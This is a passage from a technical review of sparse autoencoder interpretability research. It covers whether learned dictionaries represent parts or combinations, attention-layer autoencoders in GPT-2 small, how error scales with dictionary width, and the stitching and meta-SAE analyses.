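A dictionary of parts should handle a combination that never occurred in training. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this with features in superposition, for example 100 features in 47 dimensions with ten active at a time. Feature 1 occurs only with partners from the first half of the features in the training data, and only with partners from the second half in the test data. The task is to tell from the recovered coefficients whether feature 1 is above half strength. A classifier that relies on the partners feature 1 had in training does well on familiar combinations and fails on new ones.

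To test an autoencoder's dictionary and encoder separately, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the one-pass encoder with FISTA, an iterative solver that works on one input at a time. FISTA starts with all coefficients at zero and repeatedly adjusts them together to lower the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, typically for 100 rounds or more. The researchers also gave FISTA the true dictionary, and they tried an older method that learns a dictionary by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates. They scored each method by the average correlation between the recovered coefficients and the matching true features.

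| Dictionary | Source of the coefficients | Typical correlation with true features |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's own | One-pass encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| Autoencoder's own | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by the alternating method | FISTA | 0.75–0.95, but about 0.3 with 10,000 features |
| True directions | FISTA | 0.95 or more |

With a dictionary of the true directions, accuracy on unseen combinations was about 97 per cent at every size up to 10,000 features, so a dictionary of parts can represent new combinations even in superposition. Replacing the encoder made little difference with the dictionary the autoencoder had learned, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the main problem. With 5,000 features, the learned directions had cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, an error that no solver can make up for.

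These comparisons used only 5,000 training examples, so the poor results for large dictionaries are weaker evidence than they seem. With 5,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature occurs in about ten examples. The alternating method also failed at that dictionary size.

A shortage of data doesn't fully explain the autoencoders' poor results. With 100 features, the alternating method's score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the number of examples increased from 100 to 1,000. ReLU and TopK autoencoders levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on 15 million examples and recovered every feature at the right L0, but their features were perpendicular. The two studies differ in both the amount of data and the presence of superposition, so it isn't clear which matters more.

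TopK is also an exception to the claim about dictionaries. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and its dictionary gave a correlation of about 0.87 on unseen combinations. But only 49 per cent of the latents its encoder activated were correct, so the encoder seems to be the weaker part here. An appendix to the paper also reports that FISTA consistently improved on the autoencoders' encoders, most of all on unseen combinations. This fits poorly with the main text's statement that the swap doesn't help. The safest conclusion is that both the dictionary and the encoder can fail, and that a better solver helps only once the dictionary is roughly right.

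Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the alternating method on Gemma-2-2B. Across eight text-classification tasks, classifiers averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy with its coefficients, 94.6 per cent with a TopK autoencoder's and 95.6 per cent with the raw activations. These tasks contain no deliberately withheld combinations, and according to the paper, nobody has yet built a public test for natural text that does. The failure on new combinations has therefore been shown only on toy data.

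The test is also harder than anything the 12-by-10 layer would produce. Training can't cover the layer's trillion complete outputs, but any two outputs from different heads occur together on 1 per cent of inputs, so an autoencoder would be trained on every pair many times. Copying heads match the test more closely, because two rare names may never occur together in the training data.

### Adding features one at a time

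Looking at which latents fire tests composition more directly. If a dictionary has separate latents for parts, the latents that fire for two features together should be the union of those that fire for each feature alone. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) measured this with two scores. Recall is the share of the union that fires for the pair, and precision is the share of the latents firing for the pair that belong to the union.

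Composed latents do badly on this test. In Till's example, the latents "1 alone", "2 alone" and "1 and 2 together" score zero on both precision and recall. The diagonal latents that Anders and colleagues found are harder to spot. Red alone activates "red triangle" and "red square", and triangle alone activates "red triangle" and "blue triangle". At equal strengths, the two together activate only "red triangle", so precision is perfect but recall is one third.

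Bolik and colleagues built activations from 10, 50 or 100 nearly perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Each feature was active on 20 per cent of inputs, independently of the others and always at strength 1. They trained ReLU autoencoders with widths from 8 to 100 on 15 million activations and tested every pair of features. Recall and precision were mostly between 0.8 and 1. When a dictionary was too narrow, recall usually fell first, meaning that expected latents were missing.

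The pattern held with up to 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. Very narrow dictionaries scored poorly, and scores rose sharply as the width approached the number of features. With 5,000 features, some dictionaries passed with fewer latents than features. Bolik and colleagues also took directions from a dictionary trained on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model, to make the geometry more realistic. With these directions, scores dipped at widths around 200 and recovered in wider dictionaries.

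These scores are encouraging, but the test inputs are much simpler than the training data. With 100 features, each active 20 per cent of the time, a typical training input has 20 active features, while the test inputs have one or two. With 5,000 features, the average is 1,000 active features in 1,000 dimensions, which is far too many for the usual results on sparse recovery to apply. A dictionary could therefore respond consistently to isolated features and still fail to separate them on a typical input. Bolik and colleagues got similar results at higher and lower rates of activity in the small model. They also warn that a very narrow dictionary can score well just because many inputs activate the same coarse latents.

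The result suggests that training can find latents that add when attention heads' outputs add. The experiment most closely resembles heads that switch on and off independently. A head that always writes one of ten vectors differs from this setup, and the experiment never combines more than two parts.

### Yellow shovels

Bolik and colleagues then ran a similar test on real language models. For each of 200 nouns, they compared a sentence such as "This is a shovel." with versions containing up to five adjectives, such as "This is a yellow shovel." They looked only at the latents active on the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so they expected the noun's latents to stay active and latents for the adjectives to become active too.

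Adding adjectives to a noun typically removed between 20 and 60 per cent of the noun's latents. In all the models tested, the loss after one adjective was smallest in the early layers, grew with depth and levelled off at about 50 per cent in the deeper layers. The first adjective usually removed the most latents. Going up to five adjectives increased the loss by roughly 20 percentage points, with most of the increase by the second adjective. The models included Gemma 3 270M, larger versions of Gemma 3, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

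A dictionary of parts can produce the same number, so the number doesn't show that the lost latents stood for combinations. Suppose that, in the twelve-head layer from before, the adjective changes what some randomly chosen heads write. A latent disappears if any of the heads it covers has changed.

| Heads that change | Loss with one head per latent | Loss with two heads per latent | Loss with four heads per latent |
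|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 17% | 32% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| 4 | 33% | 58% | 86% |
| 6 | 50% | 77% | 97% |

Losing about half of the active latents is consistent with six heads changing if the dictionary represents parts, three or four if it represents pairs, and one or two if it represents blocks of four. The calculation rules out only a dictionary with a latent for every complete output, which would lose its single active latent whenever any head changed. Real dictionaries keep many of the noun's latents, so they are far from the extreme case in the objection.

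### Why the latents disappear

One explanation is that a composed latent such as "yellow shovel" replaces the "shovel" latent. This resembles absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause. The Gemma dictionaries use Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption by fitting nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, yet they lose latents in much the same way as the others. This evidence is modest, because the training doesn't eliminate absorption and the other dictionaries belong to different models. New latents that fire for "yellow shovel" but for neither word alone would be a clearer sign of composition, but the lost-latent rate doesn't count them.

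Another possibility is that the activation itself has changed. In the toy test, the activation for a pair is exactly the sum of the activations for its parts, but this may not hold in a transformer. When "yellow" comes before "shovel", heads at the noun can attend to it, and because each head's attention weights sum to one, this leaves less weight for other tokens. If a head puts a weight of 0.4 on "yellow" and the scores for the other tokens stay the same, its previous output shrinks to 60 per cent. Some latents may then fall below their thresholds. Others should switch off anyway, such as a latent for nouns that come straight after "a".

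The loss grows with depth, which supports this explanation because deeper layers have had more chances to mix in the adjective. A follow-up test, in which Bolik and colleagues applied the same autoencoder to earlier layers, also supports it. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. On the noun, about 80 per cent of these then had readings close to zero before the threshold was applied, as expected if the feature had faded. In Mistral 7B, however, almost all such readings were clearly negative. The test also assumes that an autoencoder trained on one layer gives meaningful readings in another.

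The expectation that a shovel's latents should stay active when its colour changes is also a human one. In a separate experiment, Bolik and colleagues grouped words by how many latents they shared and compared the groups with human categories such as birds. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best layer of Gemma 3 270M scored 0.42, while grouping by the cosine similarity of the raw activations scored 0.47. So there is no strong reason to think that the latents active on "shovel" are mostly the ones a person would list for shovels.

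The encoder may also miss features that are still there. "Yellow" could interfere with the reading for "shovel" and push it below the threshold. To test this, Bolik and colleagues added random dictionary vectors to the noun's activation. In the Gemma models, positive amounts of these vectors caused losses comparable to those from real adjectives in some early and middle layers, but the losses didn't grow with depth as they did with adjectives. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, both positive and negative amounts caused heavy losses. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference may contribute but doesn't explain the whole pattern. The random vectors are a crude stand-in for an adjective, however, because the test sums as many as 2,000 of them and scales the result to the length of the original activation.

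TopK dictionaries, such as those for GPT-2, have a fixed L0, so each additional latent on the noun pushes out another. Some loss of latents is therefore unavoidable, and a lost latent may be due more to the activation rule than to the network.

A changed activation seems to best explain much of the loss in Gemma, but composed latents could account for some of it. A near-zero reading can mean either that the feature is gone or that the encoder missed a weak feature. Running FISTA on these activations with the same dictionaries would help identify encoder errors. Connecting the losses to attention heads would also require keeping the heads' attention weights fixed while adding the adjective, because the residual stream mixes the heads' outputs with those of the MLPs.

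## What dictionaries trained on attention layers show

Researchers can avoid this mixing by training a dictionary on a single attention layer before its output reaches the residual stream. Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues did this for every layer of GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Their dictionaries are now dated. They mostly followed the L1 recipe of Bricken and colleagues, and newer methods might give different numbers. But they still show what a dictionary learns from the outputs of twelve real heads.

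### Keeping the heads' outputs separate

Kissane and colleagues trained each dictionary on the heads' 64-number results, $r^h$, placed end to end before the output map:

$$z = (r^1, r^2, \ldots, r^{12})$$

The first 64 of the 768 coordinates belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on. A separate dictionary for each head would have been simpler but couldn't have found a feature that several heads write together.

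The layer's output is $W_O z$, so multiplying each dictionary vector by $W_O$ turns any exact sum for $z$ into an exact sum for the output. Kissane and colleagues therefore expect to find the same features at both sites. Training could still favour different dictionaries, because $W_O$ changes lengths and angles. Outputs of different heads are always perpendicular in $z$, even if they oppose each other in the residual stream. In the earlier example, merging two opposing unit vectors halved the L1 penalty. If the vectors have unit length in $z$ instead, merging them there lowers the penalty only from 2 to 1.41. The penalty therefore favours merging opposing heads, such as 10.0 and 10.7, less strongly in $z$.

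This site also makes it possible to credit latents to heads. Cutting a latent's decoder vector $d_j$ into twelve blocks gives each head a share:

$$c_{j,h} = \frac{\lVert d_j^h \rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_j^{h'} \rVert}$$

A latent that only one head writes has a share of 1 for that head. If all twelve contribute equally, each has 1/12.

The shares are computed from the dictionary's weights, so they don't show which heads made a latent fire on a particular word. To find that, Kissane and colleagues split up the latent's pre-activation, which is a dot product with $z$ plus a bias. The dot product is a sum of twelve terms, one for each head. With the attention weights held fixed, each term splits further into contributions from earlier tokens.

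### How well the dictionaries work

Kissane and colleagues also trained dictionaries on one layer of the two-layer research model GELU-2L and one layer of Google's Gemma-2B. The "interpretable" column gives the share of 30 randomly chosen live latents that two of the researchers could clearly explain.

| Layer (counting from zero) | Width | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
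| GPT-2 small, 0 | 24,576 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, 1–10 | 24,576 (49,152 in layers 5 and 7) | 15–21 | 76–90% | 60–97% |
| GPT-2 small, 11 | 24,576 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| GELU-2L, 1 | 16,384 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 16,384 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

"Loss recovered" compares the effect of replacing a layer's output with the dictionary's reconstruction to the effect of deleting that output. If deletion raises the prediction loss by 0.5 and replacement raises it by 0.1, the dictionary has recovered 80 per cent. Because the score depends on how much deletion raises the loss, it can't be used to compare reconstruction error between layers. The samples of 30 latents are also small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the interpretable share in layer 8 of GPT-2 small runs from 41 to 77 per cent.

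In most layers of GPT-2 small, L0 is somewhat above the number of heads, so there is room for one active latent per head. This doesn't show that the layers have about 20 active parts, because Kissane and colleagues generally aimed for an L0 of 20, following Bricken and colleagues. If the heads in the 12-by-10 example are split into groups of three, a width of 24,576 also has room for a latent for every combination of outputs within each group, which takes 4,000 latents. It doesn't have enough room if the groups have four heads.

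### What the latents stand for

Three kinds of latent appeared in all the models. Induction latents predict that a particular token comes next because it followed the current token earlier in the text. Local context latents are active for a short stretch of text, such as a question that starts with "Which". The third kind tracks the text's general topic, such as pets. In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues also found latents for duplicated words, names about to be repeated and the next item in a numbered series.

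The induction latents show how one head behaviour becomes many dictionary entries. In GELU-2L, one latent fires when "board" should come next by induction. Head 1.6, an induction head, accounts for 94 per cent of the variance in what the heads contribute to this latent, and most of that comes from earlier occurrences of "board". Kissane and colleagues then found 586 other latents in which head 1.6 had a share of at least 0.6, about 5 per cent of the live latents in the dictionary. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for induction behaviour, compared with 3 of 500 latents to which the head contributed little.

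A complete family would need one latent for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, three times the dictionary's width. Kissane and colleagues warn that larger models may need extremely wide dictionaries if many such families exist. The number of latents needed grows only linearly, as with the copying heads considered earlier.

One latent in layer 9 of GPT-2 small seems to complete phrases of the form "three and a half". This requires a conjunction, because "half" is likely only when "and a" follows a number. A single attention head can compute this conjunction, as an MLP could, because its attention score depends on both the current token and an earlier one. The head can therefore write "half" only when the two tokens fit together. This conjunction needs one extra latent, regardless of how many other heads the layer has.

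### Heads with several roles

Kissane and colleagues studied what each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads does by inspecting the ten latents with the largest share for that head. For 14 heads, all ten were closely related. From the other 130, they estimated that about 90 per cent of the heads have several roles.

The latents for head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. Kissane and colleagues checked this without using a dictionary. They wrote test sentences for both tasks and removed each head of layer 10 in turn. Removing 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks.

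The overall figure is less certain than this example. Eight more heads had only one or two latents that didn't fit the head's main role, and counting these heads as single-purpose lowers the figure to 85 per cent. The figure also depends on what counts as a single role. All ten latents for head 5.10 respond to the topic of the text, but Kissane and colleagues listed the head as having several roles because the topics were unrelated.

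The survey provides little evidence about combinations, because a latent with a large share for one head necessarily has small shares for the others. It would tend to miss a latent spread equally across four heads.

Heads that seem to have the same role can also differ. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small are both induction heads, but the latents for 5.1 tended to fire when at least two preceding tokens matched an earlier passage. Kissane and colleagues tested this on random token sequences by measuring each head's attention to the token that should come next. For 5.1, the average rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to above 0.7 with longer matches. For 5.5, it was about 0.7 even with a single match. They also took real text with longer matches and replaced a token so that only one still matched. 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

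A smaller project, *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, found no clear difference between GPT-2 small's induction heads. It trained dictionaries on single heads' queries and keys, not on their outputs. The dictionary for head 5.1 also reproduced that head's attention poorly; in one example, the weight on the correct token fell from 0.63 in the model to 0.13 in the reconstruction. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the difference that Kissane and colleagues measured directly.

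Heads 5.1 and 5.5 differ, but they aren't independent. A two-token match is also a one-token match, so when 5.1 copies a token, 5.5 will often copy the same one. There are roughly three cases for a given token: neither head copies it, only 5.5 does, or both do. Two latents per token are enough to represent these cases, or 100,000 for the whole vocabulary. If the heads copied tokens independently, there would be 2.5 billion possible pairs.

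The dictionary might still learn the wrong two latents, as with "pet" and "dog". Latents for "copied by 5.5" and "copied by 5.1" would represent the parts, but it could instead learn "short match only" and "long match", which need only one active latent at a time.

### Latents that several heads share

In GELU-2L, three heads in the same layer each account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the contributions to the latent for questions starting with "Which". The latent still looks like one feature that the heads write jointly. When it is strongly active, over 95 per cent of the variance comes from earlier occurrences of "Which", so the heads appear to be moving the same information.

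The top contributors to name latents in GPT-2 small are heads 9.6 and 9.9, the two Name Movers in layer 9. If two heads always copy the same name, a dictionary needs only one latent per name for both of them, half as many as if each head had a separate set.

A dictionary of combinations would look different, with the same blocks repeated across latents. Suppose heads A and B write ten vectors each, independently, and the dictionary has a latent for every pair. Each of A's vectors would appear in ten latents, with a different block for B each time. If the heads wrote ten features jointly, each of A's vectors would appear only once. Kissane and colleagues published the weights of all their dictionaries, so anyone could look for repeated blocks without running GPT-2.

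Another test uses the encoder. A latent for the pair $(a_1, b_1)$ must stay off when A writes $a_1$ but B writes $b_2$, whereas a jointly written latent could stay on, though more weakly, after one head's contribution is removed.

Some shared latents may be errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy dictionaries mixed correlated features when L0 was too low, so one feature's latent could also contain a third of another feature. If two heads each wrote one of those features with equal strength, their shares of the latent would be 0.75 and 0.25. The latent would look shared, but it would not represent a joint feature or a particular combination of features.

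### Names and their order

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) compares trained dictionaries with one built by hand. It uses sentences such as one in which John gives Mary a drink. Three attributes of each sentence matter for the answer: the recipient's name, the giver's name (which appears twice), and which of the two names comes first.

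Their model of an activation is

$$a \approx \bar a + u_{\text{recipient}} + v_{\text{giver}} + w_{\text{order}}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average over all sentences. To get the vector for the recipient "Mary", they averaged the activations of all sentences in which Mary is the recipient and subtracted $\bar a$. They computed such vectors from 20,000 sentences for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the 26 heads in the circuit.

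Averaging removes anything specific to a combination. If a head wrote a special vector only when Mary and John appeared together, that vector would contribute only slightly to the averages for "Mary" and "John", and their sum would fail to reproduce it. How well the sum works therefore tests whether the separate averages are enough.

With 216 names, the possible dictionaries have these sizes.

| One entry for each | Entries | Active at once |
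|---|---|---|
| Recipient, giver or order | 216 + 216 + 2 = 434 | 3 |
| Recipient with order, or giver with order | 432 + 432 = 864 | 2 |
| Complete combination | 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 | 1 |

A third distinct name would add 216 entries to the first row but multiply the last row by 214, to about 20 million.

The 434 parts worked well. To change one attribute, Makelov and colleagues subtracted its vector and added another. They then compared the model's answer with the one it gave when they inserted activations from a sentence with the changed attribute. The two answers matched more than 80 per cent of the time at every stage of the circuit they tested. This is weaker evidence for the giver's name, because the model often gave the same answer without any edit.

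They also fitted the 864-entry dictionary, in which "Mary, mentioned first" and "Mary, mentioned second" could have had unrelated vectors. It gave nearly the same reconstructions, and the difference between the two "Mary" vectors resembled the general difference between the two orders. So the vector for each combination was still largely the sum of a name vector and an order vector.

Makelov and colleagues also tried describing the sentence by its first, second and third names, but this gave a poor approximation. This makes sense because the recipient is whichever of the first two names doesn't appear again. Finding it requires comparing names, which a sum of one vector per name can't do. By the time these heads act, the network has already made that comparison, and its result is one of the parts in the description that works.

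The good result comes from one task with three sentence templates, and the researchers chose the attributes themselves. Kissane and colleagues found that the label of the order attribute was slightly wrong. In layer 5, three latents that matter for the task fire on a repeated name according to whether it first appeared before or after "and". In a test on the outputs of layers 5 and 6, changing all the names and adding filler text preserved 93 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, while changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 per cent. So a hand-made vector can work well even when its label is slightly inaccurate.

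### What training found instead

Makelov and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders at the same sites. Those trained only on the task's sentences had 1,024 latents for each 64-number activation, more than enough for the 434 parts. Changing up to six of these latents at once gave some control over the order attribute but only slight control over the recipient. In autoencoders trained on ordinary web text, it often took changes to 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. These autoencoders did about as well as ones trained on the task's sentences with their dictionary vectors fixed at random. The gap may be partly because Makelov and colleagues didn't tune the training exhaustively.

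In the queries of head 10.0, the order attribute has only two values, but the autoencoders divided it among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same order, and the sets mostly didn't overlap. If the latents represented combinations of order and name, the sentences in a set should have had names in common. The researchers' search covered such combinations but found no clear meaning in the sets.

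Makelov and colleagues' work on a toy model suggests another explanation. They drew activations from two round clouds of points and compared an autoencoder that had one latent per cloud with one that had many randomly initialised latents. With enough latents, the second had a lower loss at any strength of the L1 penalty. An attribute can therefore split across several latents because its activations vary around an average, even with nothing else to combine with.

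The same autoencoders also missed parts that they had enough latents to represent. In head 10.0's queries, they usually found a latent for almost every recipient but for no more than 22 of the 216 givers. Using 8,192 latents and 100,000 training sentences didn't change this. The givers' vectors are slightly shorter than the recipients', and more giver latents appeared when Makelov and colleagues shrank the recipients' contribution.

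For names, the trained dictionaries most resembled a code in which each latent covers a small group of names and the groups overlap, so several active latents together identify the name. Makelov and colleagues describe a dictionary with one latent per complete combination of attributes as the worst case, because changing one attribute would mean replacing the whole description. They didn't find such a dictionary, but even their widest one had less than a tenth of the latents that would require. Some latents in the keys of the Name Movers, however, combined a name with its position, which takes at most 432 latents.

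These experiments involve several attributes within a single head's activation. They show that a dictionary can represent the attributes with separate latents, but that training can fail to find those latents. They don't show how the number of latents grows as a dictionary covers more heads.

### How many heads act on a token

The answer depends partly on how many heads contribute at once. Gibson sorted the twelve heads in GPT-2 small's first layer by where they attend. Six average over roughly the last 50 tokens, three attend mainly to the last five or so, two attend to earlier copies of the current token, and one has an unclear role. So, except at the start of a text, at least nine heads add information about the preceding words at almost every position.

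The dictionary that Kissane and colleagues trained on this layer has an L0 of only 3, so it can't have a separate active latent for each of nine heads. Its latents must cover several heads or leave out much of the heads' output, and probably do both. Latents in the early layers mostly stand for single tokens or pairs of tokens, and one latent can describe several heads that respond to the same token in a fixed way. But an average over 50 different words is much harder to represent with three latents.

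The dictionary's score of 99 per cent doesn't rule out such omissions. If deleting the first attention layer raised the loss by 5, the missing 1 per cent would add 0.05 to it. When Kissane and colleagues used the dictionary's reconstruction of this layer in the task with Mary and John, the model's preference for the right name fell noticeably.

A head's breadth also affects how many latents it needs. One measure is

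$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j A_{ij}^2}$$

which equals 50 if a head spreads its attention equally over 50 tokens. Gibson uses this measure for the part of attention that depends only on position. Describing such a head token by token could take about 50 active latents. Six independent heads of this kind would take 300, but Gibson's six attend so similarly that about 50 could cover them all. In that case the latents that span six heads are the better description.

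In later layers, heads can effectively switch off. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to often puts most of its weight on the first token. If every text begins with the same marker, that token's vector is always the same. The head's output is then nearly constant, and the dictionary's fixed offset can absorb it. A count of active heads should therefore measure how far each head's output is from its average.

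Even an accurate count wouldn't give the right L0 directly, because L0 includes latents that hardly matter. In a two-layer model from *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, the keys of an induction head had an average L0 of 92, and the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.88. That probability was still 0.78 with only the strongest latent, but dropped to 0.008 without that latent.

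### Width and the number of heads

These studies don't measure how the width needed for a fixed error changes as a dictionary covers more heads, which would test the objection most directly. Kissane and colleagues' dictionaries for GPT-2 small all cover twelve heads. The dictionaries for layers 5 and 7 are twice as wide as the others without clearly better scores, but because the layers differ too, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. Comparing models doesn't help either, since Gemma-2B has only eight heads per layer, yet its dictionary has the highest L0 and the lowest loss recovered.

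Most of the single-head dictionaries that Makelov and colleagues trained on web text had an L0 between 2 and 12, so twelve of them would add up to between 24 and 144. Dictionaries for whole layers usually have an L0 of 15 to 21. This difference could mean that heads share features, or just that the wider dictionaries leave more out. We can't tell which from these figures, because the two studies used different sites and different measures of lost performance.

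The concatenated outputs $z$ would allow a cleaner experiment. One could train dictionaries of many widths on the coordinates of four, eight or twelve heads from the same layer, aiming for the same percentage error for each head. One would have to run the experiment both with a fixed L0 and with an L0 proportional to the number of heads.

For heads that independently write one of ten vectors, the earlier counting gives these widths for exact reconstruction.

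| Heads covered | Width with L0 fixed at 4 | Width with L0 equal to the number of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 400 | 80 |
| 12 | 4,000 | 120 |

Real heads would give larger numbers, but the shape of the curves would still matter. If the width grew exponentially even when L0 was allowed to rise with the number of heads, the objection would apply to the dictionaries that training finds, even though a dictionary of parts exists. If the width grew linearly, exponential growth at a lower L0 would come from the limit on L0.

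A control experiment could test how much the dependence between heads matters by taking each head's output from a different, randomly chosen token. This would preserve each head's distribution of outputs but make the heads independent. Comparing dictionaries trained on the shuffled and real activations at the same L0 would show how many fewer latents a dictionary needs because the heads act together. The same test would work for replacement layers, which are meant to reproduce the attention layer's computation as well as its output.

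## What happens as dictionaries grow

The studies of attention layers don't vary the number of heads that a dictionary covers, but other researchers have trained dictionaries of many widths on the same activations. In the layer of twelve heads with ten directions each, the first 120 latents can represent parts, and any beyond that can only represent combinations or repeat what the dictionary already has. Nobody knows how many parts a layer in a real model has, so the extra latents in a wider dictionary could be features that a narrower dictionary missed, finer versions of the narrower dictionary's latents, or combinations.

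### How error falls with width

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-4's residual stream. With width $n$ and L0 $k$, the share of variance left unexplained is approximately

$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. At an L0 of 32 the exponent on $n$ is −0.16, so doubling the width removes about 11 per cent of this term. At an L0 of 128, doubling the width removes 14 per cent, so extra width helps more when more latents may be active.

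The second term doesn't depend on width. At an L0 of 32 it is 0.20, so even an enormous dictionary would leave a fifth of the variance unexplained. The formula must fail eventually, because an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active latent. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected to need the second term. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, which extra latents hardly help to reconstruct.

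Increasing the number of latents from 131,072 to 16 million at an L0 of 32 lowers the total error from 0.42 to 0.30, but the remaining error still worsens the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their 16-million-latent autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

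*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar curves for vectors that represent scientific abstracts. At an L0 of 16, error fell as $n^{-0.12}$ for astronomy and $n^{-0.13}$ for computer science. The GPT-4 formula gives an exponent of −0.13 at the same L0. The agreement may be partly luck, since the fits for abstracts have no constant term.

### New concepts and narrower ones

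Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. After training, about 1, 2.7 and 12 million were still alive. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a time.

The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven more specific ones, which is an example of feature splitting. But the two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, and the smallest has nothing like them.

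Templeton and colleagues also looked for latents for several hundred concepts drawn from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept if the word's frequency in the training text was above roughly one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Even the widest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although the model can list them all. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature.

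If combinations followed the same rule, most of them would get latents only in very large dictionaries. Suppose two heads copy names independently, and each of two particular names turns up once in 10,000 tokens. A latent for either name would need a dictionary with about 10,000 live latents, but a latent for the pair would need about 100 million. Common pairs would need much smaller dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues tested the rule only on concepts that a single word can name, so it may not hold for combinations.

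They also point out that a dictionary can represent a concept without a dedicated latent. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a wider dictionary is new, which examples like San Francisco don't show. They used "stitching", adding one latent from the wider dictionary to a narrower one and checking how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent contains information that the narrower dictionary lacked. If it rises, the narrower dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now counts it twice.

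They used eight autoencoders on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. An earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for the two narrowest. For each of the 1,536 latents in the wider dictionary, they found the most similar decoder vector in the narrower one and tested the latent's effect.

| Closest match in the narrower dictionary | Latents that lowered the error | Latents that raised it |
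|---|---|---|
| Cosine of 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Cosine above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

They call the latents in the top row novel. For this pair of dictionaries, 43 per cent of the wider dictionary's latents are novel, and adding all 657 of them to the narrower dictionary cut its error by almost 10 per cent. One novel latent fires on "make sure". Its nearest counterpart in the narrower dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with it and fires on words like "suggest" and "note".

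Random variation between training runs probably explains little of this. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width, 94 per cent of the latents had a match above 0.7.

Leask and colleagues replaced groups of latents in the narrower dictionary with the closely matching groups from the wider one. These swaps almost always lowered L0 but usually raised the error slightly. So the wider dictionary's matching latents mostly make the description sparser and add little information.

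Bussmann and Leask also built dictionaries by collecting novel latents from several widths and leaving out close matches. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Another, with 40,214 latents, reconstructed better than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. Both results would be expected if many of the ordinary dictionary's latents are there to keep L0 low. They don't prove that the collected latents are parts, because a weaker sparsity penalty would also have raised L0 and lowered the reconstruction error.

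The cosine threshold is a poor way to detect combinations. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of equal strength, a latent for "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the threshold. A latent that combines three such parts has a cosine of 0.58 with each and would count as novel. The error test catches some of these mistakes, because adding the three-part latent to a dictionary that already had all three parts would count them twice and raise the error. Only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised the error.

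Leask and colleagues found latents that closely matched several latents in a narrower dictionary, as a latent for "blue square" would match those for "blue" and "square". Ordinary feature splitting wouldn't produce such latents, so the researchers took them as a sign of composition and looked for a way to break them up.

### Breaking latents into shared parts

A meta-SAE is a second autoencoder trained on the decoder vectors of the first. This one was trained on the 49,152 vectors of one GPT-2 dictionary, and it approximated each vector with about four entries from its own dictionary of 2,304.

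Many of the results make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system breaks into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to choose the matching latent from five. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

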